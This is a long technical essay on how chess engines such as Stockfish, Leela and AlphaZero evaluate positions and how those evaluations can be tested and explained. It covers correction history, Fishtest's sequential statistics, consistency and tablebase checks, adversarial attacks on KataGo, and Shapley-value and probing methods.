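In the first version, described in Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*, "similar" meant having the same pawns on the same squares. The program keeps a table with one number, h, for each pawn structure. After searching a position, it works out an update u from the difference between the search result and the evaluation. Deeper searches produce larger updates, up to a maximum of 512. The program leaves out positions where the best move was a capture, since the evaluation is not supposed to foresee those,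 and positions where the search stopped early because one move was already good enough. It then changes the table and the score by

h ← h + u − h × |u| / 1,024

corrected evaluation = evaluation + h / 32

Suppose h is 0 and a search gives an update of −320. The correction then lowers the evaluation of the next position with the same pawns by 10 units. A second update of −320 brings h to −540 and the correction to about −17 units. The last part of the first formula keeps h between −1,024 and 1,024, so the correction can never exceed 32 units in either direction, or about 9 centipawns on the scale of January 2024.

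The change passed both of its tests. In the slower one, the new version won 24,626 of 97,422 games and lost 24,178, a gain of about 1.6 Elo. In September 2024, *Dev Builds » 20240909-1543* (Xu, 2024) added a second table for positions with the same material. Eight days later, *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901* (Xu, 2024) added three more, including one for major pieces and one for minor pieces. *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346* (Monroe, 2025) used the correction history for a second purpose, to make the search less likely to skip moves.

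The developers choose only which positions count as similar, and the program finds the faults itself during the game. It can therefore correct a misjudgement that nobody has noticed, but it will also apply the correction to positions that have only their pawns in common. If an attack makes the evaluation too high in one line, the program may also lower the score in another line where the attacking pieces are gone.

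In a fortress the pawns often stay fixed for a long time, which should suit this method. Stockfish 18's announcement says that correction history and other refinements made the program significantly better at evaluating fortresses and detecting stalemates, but it does not separate their effects. Correction history can use only what the search has found, and a search whose leaves all have the same inflated score will return that score. The method therefore probably also depends on repetitions, which count as draws, and on the fifty-move damping, since both can make the search return a score lower than the evaluation.

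With this route, the corrected score of a position depends on what the program searched before, so an auditor can no longer reproduce it from the position and the network's weights alone. Since December 2025, the processor threads that search in parallel have shared their correction tables. anematode (2025) notes in *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* that the threads write to these tables without taking turns, so two runs from the same position may apply different corrections. The version with shared tables passed every test, with thread counts from 1 to 256.

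### Removing the second network

Linmiao Xu's small network was very weak outside the lopsided positions it was trained on. According to the commit message in Bandihole's thread, when the network scored every position, it lost by 318 Elo to a network of the same size trained on ordinary data. Stockfish became about 2 Elo stronger when it used the small network only for lopsided positions.

One user in the thread reported that the new version searched up to four times as many positions per second in won positions, but did worse than Stockfish 16 on every collection of test positions the user tried. Another user replied that such collections are irrelevant to engine development. They are irrelevant if the aim is to win games, but a collection of hard positions can reveal a rare fault that barely affects average results.

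In June 2024, Xu (2024, *Dev Builds » 20240601-1756*) added a safeguard that made the program evaluate a position again if the small network's score was near zero. By early 2026, the program used the small network whenever the material difference exceeded 962 units (about four and a half pawns), and also used the main network if the small network's score was between −277 and +277.

The safeguard could not help when the small network gave a large score that was wrong. In a fortress, one side may be a rook ahead and still have no way to win. If the small network scores such a position at +600, the program never runs the main network. Shawn Xu found an example in the games played to test removing the small network. The program had used the small network for every position in the fortress because the material difference was above the limit.

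*Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (Anematode, 2026) removed Stockfish's small network on 4 May 2026, although the change had failed both of its tests. Without the network, Stockfish won 8,492 fast games and lost 8,795, a deficit of about 3 Elo. In much longer games it won 99,181 and lost 99,760, a deficit of about half an Elo point. The network was removed mainly because the developers had to train and maintain two designs, and the small one had never received the threat inputs.

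Anematode also argued that the small network's scores were harming play, because removing the network slowed the program by 2.5% and the tests showed a smaller loss of strength than that slowdown should cause. The fast games give this argument little support. If a 46% loss of speed lowers strength by 68 Elo, a 2.5% loss should lower it by about 3 Elo, which is what the test found. The evidence that removing the network improved the scores therefore comes mostly from the longer games and the fortress.

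Stockfish 19's announcement says that retiring the second network made the program stronger in positions where that network had underperformed. On 10 May, Nurnberg (2026, *Dev Builds » 20260510-0944*) had also deleted the function that counted material, since its only remaining use was to choose between the networks. That function had made the diagnosis possible, because anyone could compare its result with the limit and see which network had scored the fortress. The developers corrected the fault by removing the whole small network, and nobody had to explain why it got the position wrong.

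## What can be checked by testing behaviour alone?

The Stockfish developers test a new network on Fishtest the same way they once tested a new penalty for trapped rooks. The method doesn't require anyone to read the evaluation, so they could keep using it after the change to neural networks. Fishtest already used the same kind of statistical test in October 2013, seven years before Stockfish had a network, when Ajedrecista and Linscott discussed its settings in *sprt and margin of error*.

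### When to stop a match

Small improvements take far more games to detect than large ones, so Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test instead of fixing the number of games in advance. As results come in, the test compares the hypothesis that the new version is no stronger with the hypothesis that it is stronger by a set amount.

Each hypothesis implies certain chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Call them w₀, d₀ and l₀ for the first hypothesis and w₁, d₁ and l₁ for the second. After W wins, D draws and L losses, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) in Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, a simple version of the test, is

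LLR = W × ln(w₁/w₀) + D × ln(d₁/d₀) + L × ln(l₁/l₀)

Suppose 47% of games are draws under both hypotheses. If the versions are equally strong, the new one wins 26.5% of games and loses 26.5%. If it is about 1 Elo stronger, it wins 26.65% and loses 26.35%. Each win then adds 0.00564 to the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), each loss subtracts 0.00568, and draws don't change it.

The match stops when the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) reaches about 2.94 or −2.94. These limits follow from the error rates the developers accept, which are that a useless change should pass only 5% of the time and a good one 95% of the time. A good change is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely to pass. The pass rates have this ratio if every passing match ends with results that are 19 times as likely under the second hypothesis, that the change is good, so the upper limit is ln 19, or about 2.94. The same argument for failing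 gives −2.94.

The 5% applies to each test, and a change normally has to pass two tests, one with short games and one with longer games. Out of 1,000 changes with no effect, about 50 would pass the first test and at most two or three would pass both.

### Two Elo in 63,424 games

In November 2025 the developers tested SFNNv10, the design that gave the network threats as inputs. According to Next Chess Move, the new version won 16,956 of 63,424 short games, lost 16,591 and drew 29,877. It scored 50.29%, which corresponds to a lead of 2.0 Elo.

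With the example's probabilities, the simple formula gives an LLR of only 1.5 for these results, so the match would have continued. Fishtest calculated 2.93 and stopped the match because it counts games in pairs. The two versions play each opening twice, once with each colour. If the opening favours White so much that White wins both games, each version scores one point, and the pair reveals little about which is stronger. Counting the games separately would treat them as a win and a loss, which adds noise. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* says that counting the five possible pair scores, from 0 to 2 points, saves a substantial number of games. In this match it nearly halved the variance, so counting games separately would have required almost twice as many for the same precision.

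Fishtest states its hypotheses in normalised Elo, which measures the lead against the typical variation in the results. One unit is about 1/347 of a standard deviation. The standard deviation per game, worked out from the pairs, was 0.264, so the observed lead of 0.00288 above an even score was t = 0.0109 standard deviations. The short test compared a gain of zero with a gain of two units, or t₁ = 0.00576, which in this match was just over 1 ordinary Elo. With N games, the LLR is approximately

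N × t₁ × (2t − t₁) / 2 = 63,424 × 0.00576 × (0.0218 − 0.00576) / 2 = 2.93

The new design also passed two tests with longer games. The table gives the gains and their approximate 95% margins, calculated from the results for pairs.

| Games | Number | Wins | Losses | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 63,424 | 16,956 | 16,591 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| Longer | 27,876 | 7,417 | 7,110 | 3.8 ± 2.0 |
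| Longest | 12,458 | 3,353 | 3,102 | 7.0 ± 2.7 |

The network seems to gain more when it has more time, but the sequential probability ratio test is a poor way to measure this. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, notes that the test indicates which hypothesis is closer to the truth, not the exact difference. A match that stops as soon as the results look good enough also tends to stop after a lucky run, which inflates the estimate. Fishtest corrects for this when it estimates Elo from such a match.

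The gain also depends on the computer. On ARM processors, the type used in most phones, the developers measured a gain of 13.9 Elo in 73,728 of the longer games, about 10 Elo more than on Fishtest. They had improved the code slightly between the two tests, but that added about 1 Elo in a later match. The rest of the difference probably comes from how fast each type of processor can run the old and new networks, which has nothing to do with how well either network judges a position.

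These figures don't show why the threat inputs help, or where the network became worse. A network could gain 3 Elo in 99% of games but lose 100 Elo in the remaining 1%, where the pawns are completely blocked. Its average gain would be 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 100, or about 2 Elo, the same as in the short test. Fishtest would probably accept it, even though it would be worse for someone who analyses blocked positions.

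A match can also miss errors in evaluation because both sides run nearly the same program and may misjudge the same positions. If both overrate the same kind of position, neither will deliberately steer the other into it, and the mistake will seldom decide a game. Fishtest uses a chi-squared test to find volunteers' computers whose results differ too much from the rest, but this protects the match only against faulty machines, not against faults in the network.

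### Checks without the right answer

Nobody knows the correct evaluation of most chess positions, but some pairs of positions must have the same evaluation. If a program scores two such positions differently, at least one score is wrong, even though nobody can tell which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this to look for mistakes in Leela and Stockfish.

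"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" uses four checks on chess evaluations. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. If White and Black swap places, the player to move should have the same prospects as before. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights should not change the evaluation, because the rules are then the same in every direction. The score should also stay nearly the same after the program's own recommended move, because it should already be based on best play.

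For three of the checks, the researchers used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. For the rotations and reflections, they generated 200,000 positions with eight pieces and no pawns, and recorded the largest difference in score among seven transformed boards. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation and gave a score from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table gives the share of positions where two scores differed by more than the stated amount.

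| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large failures were rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). Some were plain blunders. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White could force checkmate.

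Leela's scores became more consistent with more search. In the recommended-move check, scores differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions when Leela evaluated only one position, in 0.2% when it searched 400 and in 0.03% when it searched 3,200. The first figure comes closest to testing the value head by itself. Inconsistencies are therefore much more common in the learned evaluation than in the full program's scores, where search hides most of them.

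Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures deliberately, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly kept the positions with the largest inconsistencies, exchanged pieces between them and made small random changes. With Leela now searching 1,600 positions, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the algorithm found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. A low failure rate on ordinary positions is therefore little protection against someone who looks for failures.

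### Was the handcrafted evaluation more consistent?

Stockfish 15.1 still contained both the handcrafted evaluation and the network, so Fluri and colleagues could run the same checks on each. They first adjusted how many positions each version searched until it was about as strong as Leela searching 400 positions. This took about 81,000 positions with the network and about 4.1 million with the handcrafted evaluation. They then ran the handcrafted version again with only 81,000 positions. The table gives the share of differences above 0.25.

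| Check | Network, 81,000 | Handcrafted, 4.1 million | Handcrafted, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Swapped colours | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Rotation or reflection | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

At equal strength, the handcrafted version of Stockfish was more consistent than the network version, but it searched fifty times as many positions. With the same amount of search, it was about as consistent as the network version on two checks and clearly worse on the other two. Fluri and colleagues took this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more than the type of evaluation. They also warned against comparing these rates with Leela's, because Stockfish's conversion to winning chances reaches 100% too readily, which exaggerates the differences.

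The row for swapped colours gives almost no information about either evaluation, because both treat White and Black alike. A swap leaves the network's output unchanged and only reverses the sign of the handcrafted score, so the failures in that row must come from the search and the adjustments it makes to the scores.

Rotating the board does test the evaluation. A handcrafted bonus for a rook on the seventh rank or a king near its own back rank assumes that the board has a direction, but without pawns it has none. This is probably why the handcrafted version failed the rotation check more than three times as often as the network. Anyone could have predicted this fault from the handcrafted terms. The network also has to learn to ignore the board's direction in such positions, and nobody can confirm that it has by reading its weights.

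### Bug or feature?

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023), in *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, applied it to more than 40,000 positions and found considerable deviations in Stockfish 15 for every relation they tried. One relation, which produced very few violations, required that the score not fall when a piece was replaced with a stronger one, such as a rook with a queen. Even this rule has exceptions, since the queen's extra power can leave the opponent in stalemate, which is a draw.

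The tests allowed small differences between scores. Two scores x and y passed if |x − y| was at most ε centipawns or if their relative difference, |x − y| / (|x| + |y|), was at most δ. With typical limits of ε = 25 and δ = 0.25, scores of 1,000 and 1,100, which both indicate an easy win, pass because their relative difference is about 0.05. Scores of 50 and 150 fail because they differ by 100 centipawns and their relative difference is 0.5.

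Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* and got much the same results. With swapped colours, about 31% of positions failed under the strictest limits and 10% under the loosest. But they doubted that the test conditions were fair. Stockfish had searched only ten half-moves deep, and many of the positions were random arrangements of pieces. Four strong players they interviewed all said a depth of ten was too low for any purpose.

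Searching deeper didn't help by itself. On the original positions, a search 15 or 20 half-moves deep raised the failure rate for swapped colours by about 7 percentage points. Using realistic positions lowered the failure rate. On 21,000 positions from Lichess games, searched to a depth of 20, the failure rate for left-right reflections averaged 3.4% across all the limits, and was close to zero when the limit allowed a difference of more than 30 centipawns.

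Some differences remained even in real games. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns at depth 20. With the colours swapped, it gave the same side an advantage of 2.17. The two scores agreed at depth 19 and again from depth 25. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the two scores always agreed once the search was deep enough. Martin and colleagues concluded that such a depth exists for any position, but 200 examples cannot establish that.

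They then traced the cause in the code. Stockfish generates legal moves in an arbitrary order, which changes when the board is reflected. The order affects which moves the search examines first, and therefore which ones it skips. They made two modified versions of Stockfish that generated the moves in matching orders for a position and its transformed copy. At depth 10, this removed more than 95% of the differences in random positions and about 64% in the Lichess positions. At depth 20, it completely removed only 10% in random positions and 5% in the Lichess positions, though it reduced about half to an amount they considered small. The largest differences occurred where Stockfish had found a forced checkmate on one board and missed it on the other.

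Martin and colleagues called this a feature and not a bug. A fixed order would take time to compute and would not make Stockfish stronger, so the developers have no reason to impose one. Méndez and colleagues had treated the deviations as faults, and the facts fit both descriptions. At least one of the scores 0.66 and 2.17 is misleading to a player who relies on it. But correcting the evaluation would not have helped, because Stockfish's network also gives the same output for left-right reflections. An auditor who counted such failures without tracing their cause would have blamed the network for failures caused by the search.

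### Exact answers for endgames

Consistent scores can still be wrong. Checking whether a score is right requires an independent answer, which chess has when few pieces are left.

Programmers build an endgame tablebase backwards. They first mark as lost every position where the player to move is checkmated. A position is won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules repeatedly until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free tablebase for seven pieces, counting the kings, and revoof announced it on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

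Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with tablebases for three and four pieces. They used only positions where a mistake was possible and counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Without a search, Leela's policy head made mistakes in 47,581 (0.23%) of the 20.6 million four-piece positions. With a search of 400 positions, Leela made 714 mistakes, about one in 29,000. It made none in the three-piece positions with the same search.

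Haque and colleagues found more mistakes among rarer kinds of position. In endings with a queen against a rook, for example, the policy head went wrong in 2% of the drawn positions, which made up only 3.4% of that tablebase, but in only 0.15% of the won ones. This pattern suggests that Leela had seen too few of the rarer positions in training, though Haque and colleagues had not counted how often each kind occurred there.

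Most of this tests the choice of move, but a few examples test the evaluation directly. In one position, two king moves won and a third, to c3, only drew. Leela's value head gave 0.91 to the position after the drawing move, where the correct value is 0 for a draw, and 0.85 to the position after the better of the winning moves, where the correct value is 1 for a win. The search ranked the drawing move first for thousands of steps and chose a winning one only after about 12,000. In another position, the policy head ranked a drawing move first, but the value head gave the winning move a higher score, and the search quickly corrected the choice.

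According to Haque (2021), the thesis version of this work, search can even make Leela's play worse when the value head is wrong throughout a branch. Haque and colleagues left a systematic measurement of the value head's accuracy to later research. A fair test would compare its scores with game results over many positions, because a score of 0.2 in a drawn position is not necessarily a fault if it estimates the result between players who make mistakes.

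In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) extended the comparison to Stockfish 15.1 and to some endings with five pieces. Without a normal search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. A search of 400 positions greatly reduced both programs' mistakes in the four sets where it was tried.

They also found a pattern that could help predict failures. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Stockfish missed only 2,388 of about 932,000 wins. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the missed wins, but in only 57.5% of the positions that Stockfish played correctly. Stockfish was about five times as likely to miss the win when the pawn was under attack, although a person would usually capture it.

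It's unclear how many of these mistakes come from the network. Stockfish has no policy head, so even choosing a move "without search" must involve comparing positions in some way. Sadmine and colleagues also limited Stockfish's strength to 2850 Elo. This limit works by making the program choose worse moves, so it may have caused some of the mistakes.

Tablebases also cover a small and unusual part of chess. Müller's group at the University of Alberta (2024) notes that nobody can measure how close a program is to perfect play in openings and middlegames. Accuracy with four pieces is weak evidence of accuracy with thirty, where the network is mostly used.

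### How amateurs' moves beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did.

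The adversary program played against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. Like Vizvezdenec's penalty for the cornered bishop, the rule worked outside the network and fixed a fault that people could define exactly. It hardly changed KataGo's strength.

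A second adversary, trained against this protected version, found a weakness that was much harder to fix. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring, and captured it before KataGo reacted to the danger. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level already far above the best human players, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million.

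Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, although it beat a program that no professional could. Human experts could also learn the ring strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Ordinary matches had not revealed this weakness, presumably because strong opponents rarely play in a way that creates such rings.

KataGo's developers added games with the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues could still exploit the same basic fault. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports further defences. One replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to cyclic attacks, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause. The paper gives self-play as a likely explanation,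 since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn to judge these groups properly.

### What has been shown for chess

The evidence for chess is weaker because it does not include a strategy that reliably beats Leela or Stockfish. Fluri and colleagues found positions that Leela misjudges, but did not build an opponent that could reach such positions in a game and win from them. The tablebase studies found mistakes in endings, mostly in play without search, and adding search removed nearly all of them.

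Chess engines may be harder to exploit in this way. A player in a slightly worse position can often still draw, and Stockfish searches so fast that a trap would have to be very deep. But Leela, like KataGo, learned by playing against itself, and Stockfish's network learned from Leela's scores. If self-play causes the weakness in Go, the chess networks could have similar weaknesses, and Fishtest would be unlikely to find them because both sides would share them.

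Handcrafted evaluations also had systematic weaknesses, as Rybka's loss to Nakamura showed. An expert who knew that Rybka counted material could explain the loss and suggest a rule for blocked positions. Researchers could describe KataGo's losing pattern just as clearly and give the network many examples of it, but they could not identify the part of the evaluation that needed to change.

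## Can a learned score be split back into named terms?

An auditor with a list of named terms for a network's score could explain why a position scores +1.54 and which part to correct if the score is wrong. Stockfish's developers and several groups of researchers have tried to recover such a list from finished networks. A useful list has to meet three conditions. Its parts should add up to the score. The patterns it describes in some positions should also hold in new ones. The parts should match what the network uses, so that changing one of them inside the network changes the score as the list implies. The handcrafted terms met all three conditions almost perfectly, because the program computed the score from them.

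### Taking pieces off the board

Sobczyk's commit message of June 2021, which printed the thirteen classical terms, also introduced a printout for the network. According to the Stockfish source code, the program scored the position, removed one piece, scored the position again and put the piece back. It used the difference between the two scores as the piece's value, and repeated this for every piece except the kings. The table gives the values in pawns for the same position as before, with positive numbers favouring White.

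| Piece | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | +12.4 | −5.04 |
| Rooks | +6.03, +4.81 | −4.02, −3.89 |
| Bishops | +4.79, +4.54 | −3.32, −1.62 |
| Knight | +3.71 | −4.82 |
| Pawns | +2.33, +1.54, +1.16, +0.55, +0.50 | −1.81, −1.19, −0.91, −0.84, +0.12, +1.17 |
| Sum | +42.4 | −26.2 |

The piece values add up to about +16.2, but the network scored the position at +1.54. Removing pieces one at a time does not divide up the score, because it counts whatever pieces achieve together once for each piece involved. Suppose White's queen and bishop together make a threat worth 3 pawns, and neither threatens anything alone. Removing either piece ends the threat, so each gets credit for all 3 pawns, and the sum includes 6. But if two pieces do the same job, removing one changes little, so neither gets much credit and the sum undercounts the job.

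Some of the values also come from boards on which the network's score means very little. Black's pawn on h4 has a value of +1.17, as if it helped White, although the handcrafted evaluation counted it among Black's passed pawns. The pawn stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1, so removing it leaves White's king in check with Black to move, which cannot happen in a legal game. Removing Black's bishop from e8 exposes Black's king to the white queen on d8. That position is legal, but Stockfish never evaluates a position with a king in check, so the bishop's low value of 1.62 depends on a score the engine would not use.

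Each removal also reduces the piece count from 25 to 24, which switches the network to a different version of its later layers. The switch makes little difference in this position, since the other version scores the complete board at +1.60.

A removal value shows only how the score would change if that one piece disappeared. Users could print these values for nearly five years. On 19 April 2026 the developer sscg13 deleted them and added the scores of both networks that Stockfish then used. The commit message, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510* (2026), gives no reason. The values had no effect on play, so games on Fishtest could not have shown whether to keep them.

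### The two parts the program adds

The 2021 printout also split the network's score into its piece-square part and its layered part. From White's side, these were −0.57 and +2.12, which add up to the network's score of +1.54, apart from a rounding difference.

This split adds up and describes the real calculation. A reader could break the −0.57 from the piece-square part down further, into the table entries for individual pieces. But that part slightly favoured Black, who had an extra pawn, and the +2.12 from the layers put White ahead. The +2.12 has no further breakdown, so an auditor asking why the network scored White ahead would learn only that the reason was somewhere in the layers.

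The printout labelled the two parts "Material" and "Positional", and these names are unreliable too. It listed the results from all eight versions of the table and later layers. The version for 25 to 28 pieces, which applied here, gave −0.57 for material. The version for 29 to 32 pieces gave −3.38 for the same pieces on the same squares, and its total of −1.37 would have meant that Black was better. Training uses that version only on fuller boards, so it never corrected the version's output for positions with this few pieces.

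### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among its members when they are worth more, or less, together than apart. Applied to chess, the method starts with only the kings on the board and adds the other pieces one at a time. The Shapley value of a piece is the average change in the score when that piece arrives, taken over every possible order. For piece i out of n pieces,

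φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other pieces. |S| is the number of pieces in the set, and f is the score of a board with only those pieces and the kings. The factor in the first brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S arrive before piece i.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies this to chess engine scores. SHAP is a widely used set of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values. Spinnato first converts a score of s centipawns into White's winning chance, 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 s)), so a level position counts as 50%. One example has two white rooks and a black queen. With the queen removed, White's winning chances are as follows.

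| Pieces besides the kings | White's winning chance |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |

If the e4 rook is added first, it raises the winning chance by 48.3 percentage points, and the e3 rook then adds 1.4. In the other order, the e3 rook adds 48.0 and the e4 rook adds 1.7. Averaged over both orders, the e4 rook is worth 25.0 points and the e3 rook 24.7, which add up to the 49.7-point difference between two rooks and none. Removing each rook on its own from the full board would give them values of only 1.7 and 1.4 points, because the remaining rook is enough to win. With the black queen back on the board, each rook is worth 28 points and the queen −56, which leaves the winning chance at 50%.

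The choice of scale matters more than this result suggests. The second rook adds only a little to the winning chances, but it adds about five pawns when the score is converted back into centipawns. An auditor has to decide whether to divide up pawns or winning chances before calculating anything.

Spinnato's other examples include a trapped rook, the fault that Vizvezdenec corrected by hand in 2020. White's active rook on b2 contributes 56 points for White, while Black's rook on b5, hemmed in by pawns, contributes 32 points for Black. In another position, a white pawn on f4 counts against White because without it White could give checkmate on several of the altered boards. The method can also show where two engines differ. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish and Leela both scored the position in White's favor, but the white rook on f6 contributed much more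 to Stockfish's score than to Leela's.

Unlike removal values, these values add up by construction. But they apply to only one position, so the 56 points for the rook on b2 cannot be used as the value of a rook on b2 in another game. They also show how much each piece contributes, but not why. A chess player can look at the board and conclude that the black rook has a low value because it is trapped, but that explanation comes from the player.

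Spinnato's numbers also reflect the whole engine, since Stockfish searched the original position for five seconds and each altered board for a tenth of a second. The rook's 56 points therefore include the effect of tactics that the search found. An auditor interested in the network would have to apply the same formula to the network's evaluation without search.

### Scores for nearly empty boards

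Most of the boards used to compute a Shapley value look nothing like the position a player wants to understand. The formula gives every size of S the same total weight, 1/n. The 2021 position had 23 pieces besides the kings, so boards with at most ten of the other pieces would carry 11/23, or 48%, of the weight in each piece's value. The comparison with all the other pieces in place would carry 1/23.

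For the trapped rook, the average therefore includes many boards without the pawns that trap it. Its 32 points combine its value when trapped with its value when free. Spinnato warns that the values are averages over hypothetical boards, many of which could never arise from the game, and that they do not show what would happen if a player moved or lost the piece.

Some of the boards are not legal positions. If the engine rejects a board, Spinnato's program gives the move to the other side. If the engine still rejects it, the program records a 50% chance of winning, even though nothing about the pieces suggests an even position. A network such as Stockfish's would add another problem, because it chooses its later layers by the number of pieces on the board. In the 2021 position, only the complete board would use the layers for 25 to 28 pieces. All the others would use layers that training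 had fitted to emptier boards.

The kings never leave the board, so the method cannot assign them a value. Spinnato shows a position from a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov in which the best move was a quiet king move, 44.Kg1. The values highlight a black passed pawn there, but they cannot show that the king matters.

The calculation also grows quickly, because n pieces require 2ⁿ boards. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, for which the calculation took around five minutes. The 2021 position would need about 8.4 million boards, so explaining a typical middlegame requires a sample of boards.

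### Looking for Stockfish's terms in AlphaZero

Chess players usually explain a position in terms of king safety, threats and mobility rather than individual pieces, and Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation had a formula for each of these concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used those formulas to test whether AlphaZero's network had learned anything similar. The group, from DeepMind and Google Brain, included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. AlphaZero suited the question because it had learned without human games or opinions.

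AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 blocks of calculation, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers called activations. For every block, McGrath and colleagues trained probes, which are simple models that predict a chosen concept from the activations. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations, the probe's prediction for a concept c is

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b to minimise the average squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty drives most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the activations. McGrath and colleagues deliberately kept the probe simple because a powerful one could compute king safety from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then not be evidence about AlphaZero.

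For concepts, they took the terms of Stockfish 8 and its total score, and added 116 more specific ones, such as whether a player has a pair of bishops or can capture the enemy queen. The positions came from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive. Each probe for a numerical concept learned from 100,000 positions, and they tested it on 30,000 others. They measured the fit by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

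where c̄ is the average value of the concept. Perfect predictions give an r² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. At 0.75, the typical error is half as large as it would be with that guess.

They also trained probes on the network's input and on random target values. The input comparison matters because the pieces on the board already determine every Stockfish term. The network cannot add information about king safety, but it can put that information into a form that a simple probe can read.

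Early in AlphaZero's training, probes predicted Stockfish's total score very poorly, but by 64,000 of the million training steps, their r² was above 0.75 from the tenth block onwards. Many other concepts became readable at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. Probes could also detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate, with higher accuracy in later blocks. This suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible replies without any search.

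Other terms gave weaker results. The r² for threats was relatively low throughout. For threats, material and imbalance, r² peaked in an early block of the trained network and then fell sharply. The later blocks may have used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Some concepts, mostly about pawns, could hardly be recovered from any block.

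A low r² for threats is especially hard to interpret because Stockfish's term combines the presence of threats with a weight for each. AlphaZero's network could represent every threat on the board and still fit the term badly if it weights them differently. Probes for particular threats, such as a possible capture of the queen, did well, which supports that explanation.

### Twelve queens

Most of the probe's largest errors had a common cause. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of errors, about 15 positions, made by the probe that predicts Stockfish's total score from the tenth block of the fully trained network. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

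The two programs search differently, which explains the pattern. Because Stockfish used quiescence search, its handcrafted evaluation did not have to account for a queen that was about to be captured. AlphaZero had no quiescence search, so its network had to account for the capture. The probe was trained to predict Stockfish's number from activations that reflected the coming capture.

This was the first combination of concept, block and training step that McGrath and colleagues examined, not one they had searched for as a striking example. It shows that a bad fit can come from a real difference between two evaluations, and that Stockfish's formula is a questionable standard of truth in the middle of an exchange.

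### From the terms to the score

A probe shows that a term can be read from the network, but says nothing about whether the term affects the score. McGrath and colleagues therefore also worked in the other direction and predicted the output of AlphaZero's value head from six of Stockfish's terms:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and +1, the same range as the value head's output. They divided each term by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable, and repeated the fit at many stages of training.

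Material gained weight first, from about 16,000 steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Space gained weight late, and its weight stayed low. Imbalance ended with a small negative weight that made almost no difference.

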